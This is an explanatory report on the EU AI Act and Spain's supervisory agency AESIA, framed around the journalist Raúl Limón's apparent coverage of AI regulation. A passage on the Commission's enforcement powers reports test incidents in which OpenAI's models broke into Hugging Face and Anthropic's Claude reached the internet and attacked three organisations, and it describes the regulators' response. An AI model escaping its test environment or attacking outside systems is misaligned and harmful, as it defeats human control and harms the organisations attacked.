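# Raúl Limón's El País coverage of AI regulation, the EU AI Act and Spain's AESIA

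## Raúl Limón's reporting and the law it concerns

Raúl Limón is a science and technology journalist associated with the Spanish newspaper El País. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been one of the larger stories on that beat in recent years. It is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and has been in force since 1 August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, sets strict requirements for some others and leaves most alone. The Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA), based in A Coruña, does much of the supervision in Spain.

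Searches found no El País article by Limón on AI regulation and no page confirming his position at the newspaper. Such articles may well exist, since the searches covered only part of the surviving archive of his work. Without them, there is no basis for saying how he covered the Act, which experts he quoted on open models or on oversight of the most capable systems, or what he thinks of these subjects. The following account of the law and the agency draws on the public record and does not summarize his journalism.

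### The archive under his name

The pieces that do carry his name are on the website of the CILAC Forum, a Latin American and Caribbean science forum run by UNESCO's office in Montevideo. Its author page for "Raul Limon", without the accents, has nine screens of about ten entries each, usually with a date, a headline and a line or two of summary. The English version appears to be machine-translated, so its exact wording may be unreliable. For example, entries from March give the month as "Sea", because the Spanish abbreviation *mar* is also the word for sea.

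CILAC's entries for his work go back at least to January 2020, when it listed a piece on using worms, microbes and waste to revive soil contaminated with heavy metals at Aznalcóllar. The site listed that piece several times, so counting entries would overstate his output.

Twenty dated entries from August 2022 to March 2023 give a fair idea of Limón's beat, and none of them is about AI. Six are about quantum physics or quantum computing, including pieces from February and March 2023 on Google's error correction system and the danger that quantum machines pose to encryption. Other entries from those two months cover a fusion reactor project at the University of Seville, the shortage of battery materials and the Miura 1 rocket, and one is an interview with the oncologist Núria Malats. The earlier entries include pieces on data centres in space, the next generation of Wi-Fi, a laser that deflects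 lightning and the difficult early life of red kites.

One of Limón's articles about legislation is a six-point explainer on Spain's Science Law, published on 25 August 2022 to coincide with the bill's return to Congress. The conservative Partido Popular had an amendment on temporary employment, and the dispute was over whether researchers hired with public money should move to permanent contracts. Limón has therefore explained a contested bill to general readers at least once, but one explainer on employment terms is weak evidence of how he would handle a technical EU regulation.

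The entry closest to AI regulation is undated and has no headline. It is the last of ten summary lines listed by CILAC, and it describes digital rights experts who, given the advance of AI, want algorithms monitored and improved preventively so that they do not violate human rights. It omits who the experts are, how many there were, what they were responding to and whether they had the AI Act in mind. The full article was not found.

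The entries around the piece on algorithms give a rough date for it. The first entry in the list describes Ig Nobel prizes for a toilet that analyses its contents and a dead spider used as a tool, which were awarded in September 2023. A few lines further down is the recovery of contact with a space probe after its antenna had drifted out of position, which fits Voyager 2 in early August 2023. The dated parts of the archive run from newest to oldest. If the undated part does too, the piece appeared between late March and early August 2023. The AI Act was then still a draft, months away from political agreement, so the experts were not judging the finished law.

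El País appears nowhere on these pages. The site treats other journalists, including Javier Sampedro and Montero Glez, the same way, which would be consistent with a feed from a single newspaper but does not establish which one.

### What a quotation is evidence of

An article in which an expert calls for stricter rules on AI is good evidence of what the expert thinks, but much weaker evidence of what the reporter thinks. Reporters choose whom to quote, and one who quotes only campaigners, or only companies, over several years gives readers a lopsided picture, whether or not they intend to. Seeing such a pattern requires several articles. In any single piece, the reporter may have quoted the expert because the expert had just published something or was available to talk.

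Limón's own articles show how easily a source's claims can be confused with the reporter's. On 2 March 2023 he published an interview with Sergio Boixo, a physicist at Google Quantum AI, under the headline "We are very close to having an error-free quantum computer". Limón decided the forecast was worth reporting, but it is Boixo's, and Boixo works for a company that is trying to build the machine. Two weeks earlier, the headline of another Limón article said that quantum computing threatens internet security, without quotation marks or attribution. That reads more like the writer's own claim, but editors often write the headlines, and the article's summary bases the claim on an experiment with a rudimentary 10-qubit computer.

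Some of El País's AI policy coverage from the same months is by Limón's colleague Manu González Pascual and could be mistaken for Limón's. In April 2023, González Pascual interviewed Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO, who argued that technology should have to meet quality standards before it goes on sale, as medicines do. A month earlier, he reported that three members of a Spanish government advisory council on AI had resigned over a scientific agreement with the United Arab Emirates.

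Similarly, the line about algorithms is evidence that Limón reported a demand from digital rights experts for preventive monitoring, but not that he wants it himself.

### How the AI Act sorts AI systems

Ramos and the unnamed experts both wanted a technology to be checked before it does damage, which is also the main idea behind the AI Act. The European Commission's *Ley de IA* page describes the law as risk-based rules for developers and deployers of AI, tied to specific uses. Apart from a separate chapter on general-purpose models, the Act regulates what people do with AI, so the same technique can carry no duties in one product and be illegal in another.

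The Act's definitions determine whom it covers. An AI system is a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, text, recommendations or decisions. This inference distinguishes it from ordinary software that only executes rules a programmer wrote. Risk means the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system in the course of its work. If a software firm sells a program that ranks job applicants and a supermarket chain buys it, the firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer, and both have duties. *Síntesis práctica del Reglamento de Inteligencia artificial* (2025), a short legal guide in the journal *Derecom*, lists among its five essential points that the law reaches well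 beyond the people who build AI. The law also covers providers based outside Europe once they sell into the EU.

According to Casadomo (2024), a Spanish trade publication, the EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military and defence purposes or to systems used for research.

The practices at the top of the Act's risk scale are prohibited, and no paperwork can make them legal. Social scoring is the standard example, though the Act defines it more narrowly than the name suggests. The ban covers rating people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, where the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, out of proportion to the behaviour, or in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. A city that refused someone housing because of their posts online would violate the ban. A bank that looks at repayment history before granting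 a loan is doing credit scoring, which the Act covers one level down.

That level covers high-risk systems, which are legal but subject to strict duties because their use can harm health, safety or fundamental rights. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component in a product that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, such as a lift, or if its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses in areas such as education, employment, policing and border control. The list covers the program that ranks job applicants. Listed systems are exempt if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task like sorting incoming documents. The exemption does not apply to any system that profiles people, so the hiring program would most likely still count as high-risk.

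The provider of a high-risk system has to do most of the work before the first sale:

- assess the foreseeable risks and reduce them, and keep doing so for as long as the system is in use
- check that the training data are relevant and representative enough, and look for biases in them
- write technical documentation, and build in automatic logs so that someone can later reconstruct what happened
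- design the system so that a person can understand its output, overrule it and stop it
- reach a suitable level of accuracy and of security against attack

The deployer of a high-risk system must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to competent people. An employer must also tell workers before using such a system on them. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the Act, postponed the high-risk duties, so companies do not have to meet them yet.

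This would partly satisfy someone who wanted algorithms monitored preventively. For most of the listed high-risk uses, the provider assesses its own system, declares that it complies and puts it on sale. Casadomo describes high-risk systems as *autorizados*, subject to requirements for access to the EU market, which could wrongly suggest that an authority inspects each one and issues a permit. After the sale, the provider must track how the system performs and report serious incidents, and the authorities can demand the documentation and order a system off the market. These rules do include prevention, but the company selling the system carries out the initial assessment, so anyone who wanted independent monitoring would have reason to find them weak.

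Below high risk, Casadomo describes a category of limited-risk systems with very light transparency obligations. The term "limited risk" comes from summaries of the law; the Act itself lists situations in which people are entitled to know that AI is involved. The provider of a customer service chatbot, for example, must design it so that customers are told they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. These duties can apply in addition to the high-risk ones, so a chatbot that interviews job candidates would have to meet both sets. Everything else, such as a spam filter, counts as minimal risk and carries no new duties of this kind.

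### General-purpose models

Sorting by use doesn't work for a product that has no particular use. The language model behind a chatbot can also draft contracts, write code or rank job applicants, and its developer may not know which of these its customers will use it for. The Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose models, meaning models that can competently do a wide range of tasks and that others can build into their own products. These rules apply to whoever supplies the model, however it is later used. A firm that turns the model into a hiring program still has to meet the high-risk duties for that program.

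Every supplier of such a model must keep technical documentation for the authorities and tell firms that build on the model enough for them to understand its capabilities and limits. The supplier must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the material it trained the model on. Suppliers are exempt from the documentation duties if they release the model under a free and open licence and anyone can download, run and change its trained parameters, but the duties on copyright and training material still apply.

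The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks that come from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Computing power is a crude measure of capability, but a developer can estimate it before training is finished and without any agreement on how to measure intelligence. Because the presumption can be wrong in both directions, the Act lets a supplier argue that a model over the threshold is not especially capable, and lets the Commission designate a model under it.

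Suppliers in this group must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft and attack. National authorities such as AESIA supervise most uses of AI in their own countries, but the European Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office.

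## What was disputed in the AI Act, from negotiation to adoption

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and the law entered into force a little over three years later. The Commission drafts EU laws, but the elected European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, each work out their own version and then have to agree on the text. The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022, according to a timeline by the law firm Pérez-Llorca (2024). OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier, and the Commission's draft contained no rules for the models behind such chatbots. Parliament's version of June 2023 added such rules and a much wider ban on face recognition by the police. Limón's undated piece on digital rights experts comes from about the same months.

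The three institutions then negotiated a common text in closed-door talks known as a trilogue. Spain held the Council's rotating presidency, so Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for AI, represented the governments. The negotiators reached a deal late on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. Although they had fought hard over the text, Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, as reported in Plaza de Armas' *Regulación de la inteligencia artificial en el mundo*. The governments gave their final approval on 21 May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, as Smuha records in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*.

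### Face recognition by the police

Cameras with the right software can compare everyone who walks past with a list of wanted people. The Act calls this real-time remote biometric identification, a term that also covers recognising people by features such as their gait. The Commission's first draft prohibited the police from using it in public places except to search for victims of crime and missing children, prevent an attack or another imminent threat to life, or find suspects in serious crimes. Parliament deleted all three exceptions, and in December 2023 it argued with the governments, which wanted them back.

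European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, wanted a full ban on facial recognition in public spaces. In June 2021 the EU's two data protection bodies also called for a general ban. They objected that the police cannot look for one face in a crowd without scanning all the others. A judge can limit whom the police search for, but the software still scans everyone in the crowd, and people who know that may stay away from a protest.

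Errors add to the problem, because almost nobody in a crowd is wanted by the police. If the software wrongly flagged one face in 1,000, police at a station with 100,000 passengers a day would get about 100 false alarms daily, and on most days there might be no real suspect.

A child's kidnapping illustrates the governments' case against a total ban. If the police have a photograph and the city already has cameras, a ban would rule out what may be the quickest search, even if a judge approved it. Policing is also mainly a national responsibility, and a ban in EU law would take the decision away from national parliaments. The Spanish law firm ECIJA (2023) called police use of AI one of the thorny issues in the deal, in which negotiators had to account for police forces' particular needs.

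The deal kept the exceptions but attached conditions. A court or an independent authority must authorise each use beforehand. In an emergency the police can start first, but they must apply within 24 hours and, if refused, stop and delete the data. They can search for a suspect only if the crime is on a fixed list and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country that wants its police to use the exceptions must also pass its own law, which can be stricter than the Act. In return, Parliament got some new prohibitions, including one on collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases.

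These are substantial safeguards for live cameras, but the rules for recorded footage are much weaker. Running the same software on recordings is classed as high-risk rather than prohibited, and the police can apply for authorisation up to 48 hours after they start. They don't need authorisation at all to make a first identification of a suspect from verifiable facts about the crime. The data protection bodies had warned in 2021 that identifying people afterwards can be just as intrusive. Someone who attended a protest, for example, is no harder to recognise a day later. The Act also exempts national security entirely.

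### Open models and the compute threshold

Once a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, anyone can download, study and change the model, and nobody can withdraw it from circulation. Parliament's 2023 version of the Act applied its duties for large models to open ones as well. A month later, GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons and several other organisations published a joint paper asking for lighter rules for open models. They were concerned that small labs and volunteer projects might be unable to meet duties written for large companies, which would leave AI development to those companies. Openness also serves some of the purposes of regulation, since it allows outsiders to test the model.

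*The EU AI Act* (2024), a guide by the law firm Orrick, mentions a "heated debate" before adoption and describes the resulting exception for open-source general-purpose models as limited. Developers are exempt from the documentation duties if they publish the model's parameters and information about its architecture and use, so that firms building on the model can examine it themselves. The parameters reveal very little about what went into the training, so a newspaper that suspects a developer of copying its archive cannot check by downloading the model. For this reason, the duties on copyright and training material still apply.

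The licence must also allow people to access, use, modify and distribute the model, according to the wording published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. inno3's *Open Source and AI* finds that the Act's wording interprets open source narrowly. Some well-known models that their developers call open fall outside the exception. Meta's Llama 3 licence, for instance, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat such limits as disqualifying. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025) points to a separate exemption for models developed for research.

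None of this relief applies to models with systemic risk. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block a dangerous user or correct a fault for everyone at once. Anyone can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards, and a corrected version helps only if people install it. Testing before publication is therefore the last good chance to catch a serious danger, which is a strong argument for testing the most capable open models, provided the law's criteria cover the right ones.

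The Act's main test is the threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. Anyone who knows the size of a model and the amount of training text can roughly estimate where the model stands:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Calculating how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

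| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | below the threshold |
| 70 billion | 24 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | roughly at the threshold |
| 111 billion | 15 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | roughly at the threshold |
| 405 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | above the threshold |

The largest example is close to Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. Meta reported training it on 15.6 trillion tokens with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, almost exactly what the formula gives.

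The formula also shows how a capable model can fall below the threshold. Some models use only a small share of their parameters for each token, and the estimate counts only those. Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion for each token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the estimate is about 3 × 10²⁴. That is less than half the figure for the smallest example in the table, although K2 was far more capable than the 70-billion-parameter models of the year before.

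The Commission can designate such a model individually, and *Article 51* of the Act requires it to amend the threshold when necessary, for example because algorithms have improved. The boundary of the general-purpose category is just as approximate. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites the law's explanatory text, which puts it at around a billion parameters for models trained on large amounts of data without human labels.

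### Whether the duties should be binding

In November 2023, a few weeks before the deal, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models. In a joint paper they proposed that developers follow codes of conduct and publish a standard information sheet for each model, with no penalties at first. They argued that the danger lies in how people use a model, which the Act already regulated. Detailed rules for such a new technology could also go out of date quickly and would burden the few European developers trying to catch up with American companies. France and Germany had an obvious interest because they were home to Mistral and Aleph Alpha, respectively. Gabriele Mazzini, who led the Commission's drafting, also discussed the balance between controlling risks and holding back innovation with the business school IESE shortly before the Act entered into force.

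Supporters of binding duties replied that regulating uses alone puts the burden on the wrong company. A small firm that builds a hiring program on someone else's model cannot see how the developer trained that model and often cannot repair it, but the firm would be legally responsible for faults that only the developer could find. A developer can also drop a voluntary promise once keeping it becomes expensive.

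Artigas (2026) has since made a harsher version of this case in *La IA se ha caído de un guindo*, writing that the AI industry had known about its own risks for years and had spent those years avoiding supervision. She helped negotiate the law and has good reason to defend it, but the incidents of summer 2026 make her complaint harder to dismiss.

The three governments mostly lost, because the deal put binding duties on every supplier of a general-purpose model and heavier ones on suppliers of models above the threshold. Codes remained as a way to prove compliance. Under the text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, suppliers of models with systemic risk can rely on a code of practice until an official European standard is available. A supplier that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying. OpenAI and Anthropic signed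 the code in 2025, while Meta refused.

After the deal, one expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain said that Europe wanted to be a moral reference point for technology but was forgetting how hard it is to regulate and punish companies based outside Europe.

### The Commission's powers and the first cases

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but for a year the Commission could do little about a company that ignored them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* explains. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn.

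Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had said beforehand that "requests for information and, where necessary, access to models will become mandatory", according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Those 40 people work on AI safety, a small team for supervising the world's largest AI developers, but the Commission can bring in independent experts. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* explains how, under the procedure in force since 10 August, the experts are chosen, a supplier must give access to its model, and the supplier can see the file and answer preliminary findings before a fine.

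The first cases concern events from just before and around the time the new powers began. OpenAI disclosed in July that, during a test, its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape. On 9 October the European Commission's panel of independent scientists held a special meeting on loss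 of control of models, according to the Commission's *AI scientific panel* page.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. According to a Reuters story on the report, carried in Greek as Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026), the two were expected to face proceedings over the incidents they had disclosed. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, wrote that the proceedings could begin in December or slip to January. Some headlines had referred to an investigation since October, but a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, then, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings or a fine.

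The Act may also not cover the incidents. It exempts research, testing and development carried out before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Lawyers raised this in October, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented it as an open question whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes such testing as temporary, with human participants and prior approval from the authorities. An escape involving an attack on a real company's computers may look like real-world testing, but it does not fit this description because it is not a planned trial.

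The duties for models with systemic risk give the Commission a better argument. Suppliers must assess and reduce risks that may come from developing, selling or using such a model. Including development would make little sense if everything a developer did before the sale were exempt. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which fits this reading. The Commission's case would also be stronger if a company had already put the model on the market when the test took place, because the exemption covers only what comes before. The Commission has also asked the companies whether the attacks affected anyone in the EU.

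Academic researchers had made the opposite complaint about the same exemption. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the Act often does not account for how AI research works, so researchers who assume they are exempt may not be. A broad reading of the exemption would reassure them, but it would also leave the riskiest tests at the largest companies outside the Act. The Commission has reason to look for a reading that exempts academic research but not those tests, and the courts may have to decide whether the text allows it.

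### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus, the amendment in force since 27 July 2026, mainly delayed the duties for high-risk systems. It did not delay the Commission's new powers over general-purpose models. The duties for the listed high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants, were due to start on 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that they will now start on 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as lifts, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission proposed the delay mainly because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were not ready. Digital rights groups saw the delay as a retreat under pressure from industry.

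The delay also affects the police, because the rules on authorising face recognition in recorded footage are among the high-risk duties. This weaker half of the biometrics compromise does not yet apply, but the ban on live recognition has applied since February 2025. The Omnibus also added a ban, in effect since 2 December 2026, on AI tools that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

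Some of what experts and lawyers told the public in 2023 is therefore out of date. ECIJA wrote after the deal that the regulation would apply after a 24-month transition. The wait is now 40 months from the Act's entry into force for the listed high-risk uses and 48 months for AI in products. Lists of prohibited practices from before July 2026 are incomplete. The doubt about companies based outside Europe is also partly out of date, because the Commission can now fine them, although it has not yet done so.

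## AESIA and the supervision of AI in Spain

Complaints about how a Spanish employer or school uses AI go to a national authority rather than the European Commission, and in most cases that authority is meant to be AESIA. Searches found no article by Limón on the agency, so the rest of this section describes hopes for it that ministers and directors expressed elsewhere.

### How Spain set up the agency

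Spain moved early to create an agency to supervise AI. A budget law passed in December 2021, eight months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act, authorised the government to set one up. Sixteen candidates applied to host it, and in December 2022 the government chose A Coruña, in Galicia, with the unanimous backing of a consultative commission. According to ESMARTCITY (2022), the government wanted to spread state bodies around the country and hoped the agency would attract skilled workers to Galicia and help counter depopulation.

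The government approved the agency's statute on 22 August 2023, almost a year before the AI Act entered into force. The statute, published in the official gazette as BOE's *Real Decreto 729/2023* (2023), makes AESIA responsible for inspecting AI systems and punishing breaches of European AI rules. It also gives the agency a good deal of promotional work, which includes stimulating the market for innovative AI, offering companies a voluntary certificate and promoting test environments where they can try out new systems under the regulator's guidance.

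A governing council sets the agency's general direction. It consists of six representatives of various ministries, one AI expert and the agency's director, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital (2025), AESIA's parent ministry. The secretary of state for digitalisation and AI is the agency's president. Carme Artigas was secretary of state when she negotiated the AI Act.

Ignasi Belda, the first director, launched the agency in June 2024. Staff began working on site in A Coruña in February 2025, in temporary offices, because the building the city had provided needed renovation. In December 2025 AESIA published 16 guides to the AI Act, based partly on a pilot test environment with 12 high-risk systems. The guides include checklists and cover tasks such as managing risks, keeping logs and arranging human oversight. They are not binding, but a firm that sells hiring software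 can use them to prepare for duties that start in December 2027.

The same month, the council replaced Belda with Alberto Gago. In April 2026 the agency opened an "ideas laboratory", and the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital (2026) announced an advisory committee of about thirty experts for it. The experts are to propose initiatives on how AI affects women, children, disinformation and work.

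### The case for an early agency and the doubts about it

José Luis Escrivá, then the minister responsible, presented AESIA in June 2024 as a European pioneer whose functions were "key to moving towards a reliable and ethical AI", as quoted in La Moncloa's *Escrivá* (2024). In MAPFRE Global Risks' *Ignasi Belda, director of AESIA* (2026), an interview published a month after he lost that job, Belda went further and claimed that Spain is designing AI governance in Europe. Both men had an interest in the agency's reputation, and claims of leadership are hard to check.

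The decree's preamble makes the more practical argument that Spain should prepare for its obligations under the Act before they take effect. A regulator needs time to recruit people who can examine a system's training data, and companies need answers while they can still change their products. A dedicated agency can also build up expertise that a dozen separate inspectorates could not each develop.

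In September 2026, two months after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems, Gago rejected the idea that AI is "desbocada", or running wild. He called instead for more transparency and responsibility, according to Europa Press' *El director de la Aesia rechaza que la IA esté "desbocada"* (2026).

The main doubt about AESIA's independence comes from its own statute. The president calls the council's meetings, breaks its ties, proposes the director and can issue directives. The council appointed Gago on the proposal of María González Veracruz, then secretary of state (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, *Alberto Gago, new director of the Spanish Agency for Artificial Intelligence Supervision*, 2025). Ministry representatives also hold most of the council's seats. The statute provides for the agency to act with full autonomy, but defines autonomy narrowly,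 as the capacity to manage the resources it receives.

The AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently and impartially. AESIA's structure probably makes little difference when the agency investigates a private software firm. It matters more if a ministry uses AI to decide whose benefit claims to check, because the investigators would work for an agency run largely by the government they were investigating. The Spanish Data Protection Agency (AEPD) has stronger protection, since Spanish law makes it an independent authority. AESIA's promotional work is a second source of conflict, because an agency that has to help the AI sector grow may hesitate to take a promising product off the market.

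AESIA also has fewer staff than planned. The government told parliament that it expected the agency to have 80 employees by 2025, according to La Voz de Ibiza. In December 2025, AESIA (2025) expected to reach 55 in the following quarter, about two thirds of the plan. Under the statute, the ministry pays the agency's costs until a law gives it its own budget, so the ministry has a say in AESIA's money as well as its leadership.

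### A hiring tool, from complaint to sanction

A bill that the Spanish government approved in May 2026 would divide the supervision of AI by subject (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, *El Gobierno aprueba el proyecto de ley que garantizará una supervisión humana*, 2026). Existing safety regulators would continue to oversee products such as toys, vehicles and medical devices when they contain AI. AESIA would supervise most uses that have no product regulator, including those in employment, education and biometrics. The AEPD and the General Council of the Judiciary, which governs Spain's judges, would supervise some of these uses, depending on the field.

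Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the Commission's guidelines, the ban also covers recruitment, so a supermarket chain may not use video interview software that marks down job applicants whose faces look nervous. Most of the Act's duties for hiring programs do not apply yet.

Anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken the Act, including a rejected applicant, can complain to AESIA. The applicant's main difficulty is finding out how the software works. Spain has begun to deal with this for employment decisions. According to González Senosiain's *La IA ya no está en el horizonte* (2026), a rule in force since 5 October 2026 requires companies to explain in writing the algorithms involved in decisions about each person's employment.

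AESIA would then ask the software firm for its technical documentation and ask the chain how it used the scores. Both could be liable, because the Act bans both selling and using such a system. If the feature does what the applicant suspects, the agency's priority would be getting it switched off. That would help future applicants but would not reopen the applicant's own case. A court would be the better route for that.

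The interview software may run on a general-purpose model from another company. AESIA cannot punish that company for breaking the rules on models, but it can ask the Commission's AI Office for help getting information about the model. If the same company had made both the model and the software, the AI Office could supervise the software as well.

Two other Spanish authorities could investigate the same interviews. The AEPD could examine whether the chain had a legal basis for analysing applicants' faces, and the labour inspectorate could look for discrimination. AESIA's statute explicitly leaves the inspectorate's powers intact. Applicants therefore have several chances of a remedy, but the authorities have to coordinate, and applicants may not know where to start.

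The Spanish system is incomplete at the last step, which is imposing fines. El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026) reports that AESIA has had full power to impose fines since August 2025, as the government had told parliament to expect. But the ministry's note on the bill points out that Spanish law allows an authority to punish only on the basis of an act of parliament that defines the offences, penalties and procedure. AESIA's statute is a royal decree, which the government adopts without a vote in parliament.

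The ministry's reading is more convincing than El Plural's, because the AI Act requires each country to lay down its own rules on penalties and Spain has not done so. El Plural's reading has some support, since the Act is directly binding in Spain and already defines the prohibited practices and the maximum fines. But a company that AESIA fined today would have good grounds for an appeal. For now the AEPD is better placed to punish the chain, because it can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover under data protection law.

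With a valid law in place, AESIA would set the fine based on how serious the breach was, whether it was deliberate and whether the company had done it before. The company could challenge the decision directly in the administrative courts, since there is no higher official to appeal to first.

### How large a fine can be

For a prohibited practice, the Act sets the maximum at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. For a large company the higher of the two figures applies:

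maximum fine = the larger of €35 million and 0.07 × turnover

The figures are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, a large company's ceiling stays at €35 million, and above it the ceiling rises with turnover. For small and medium-sized firms, including start-ups, the lower figure applies. EU law broadly defines these as firms with fewer than 250 employees and a turnover of no more than €50 million.

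| Company | Turnover | 7% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | €2 million | €140,000 | €140,000 |
| Medium-sized firm | €40 million | €2.8 million | €2.8 million |
| Large company | €300 million | €21 million | €35 million |
| Large company | €1 billion | €70 million | €70 million |

If the interview software came from the start-up and the chain had a turnover of €1 billion, the chain's maximum fine would be 500 times the start-up's for the same banned feature. Without the rule for small firms, the start-up could be fined more than 17 times its annual turnover. The percentage also makes the fine matter to very large companies, for which €35 million would be a minor expense.

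These ceilings apply only to prohibited practices. Once the duties for high-risk systems begin, the maximum fine for breaking them will be €15 million or 3%, with the same exception for small firms. The Spanish bill added lower fines of up to €500,000 or 0.5% for minor offences, and reductions for companies that paid promptly or corrected the fault.

### The Spanish bill

The cabinet approved the bill, the Organic Law for the Good Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence, on 26 May 2026 and sent it to Congress. It was late, because the Act had required countries to name their supervisory authorities by August 2025. The bill named those authorities, set penalties and put AESIA in charge of the national test environment that the Act requires.

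The government also added rules for its own use of AI. State bodies would have had to list the AI systems they use in administrative procedures, including those that are not high-risk. A new AI officer would have coordinated how these bodies applied the rules and advised them on buying such systems. An inventory like this would be useful to AESIA and to the public, because people can't complain about a system they don't know exists. But the bill left most of the detail to later decrees, so it would not have shown on its own how much the public could see.

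After the parliamentary gazette published the text in June, ElHuffPost's *Así es la ley con la que el Gobierno quiere regular* (2026) reported that the bill worried Spain's highest data protection authority, which warned that society must be vigilant. In July CERMI, which represents people with disabilities, asked the parliamentary groups for amendments to protect their rights and prevent algorithmic bias, according to Discapnet's *El CERMI reclama que la futura ley de inteligencia artificial garantice* (2026). Hiring software that reads faces or speech, for example, may score an applicant badly because of a disability unrelated to the job.

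Congress never passed the bill. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez called an early election on 5 October, and the bill lapsed when parliament was dissolved, as González Senosiain explains. It was one of 89 government bills then in progress, according to Civio's *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen* (2026). Parliament can debate them again only if someone reintroduces them and they start from the beginning.

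The conservative Partido Popular won the election on 29 November and has an absolute majority together with the far-right party Vox, according to Europa Press' *El PP gana las elecciones y suma mayoría absoluta con Vox* (2026). The new parliament meets for the first time on 23 December, and no date had been set for the vote on a prime minister when Baraza (2026) set out the calendar in *Fechas clave tras las elecciones del 29N*. An organic law needs an absolute majority in Congress, so the two parties could pass a new version without anyone else's votes.

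The next government will have to propose something, because the Act obliges Spain to name its authorities and set penalties. The government can drop the inventory and the AI officer, which EU law does not require. It will also appoint the next secretary of state for AI, who will automatically become AESIA's president unless the government changes the statute.
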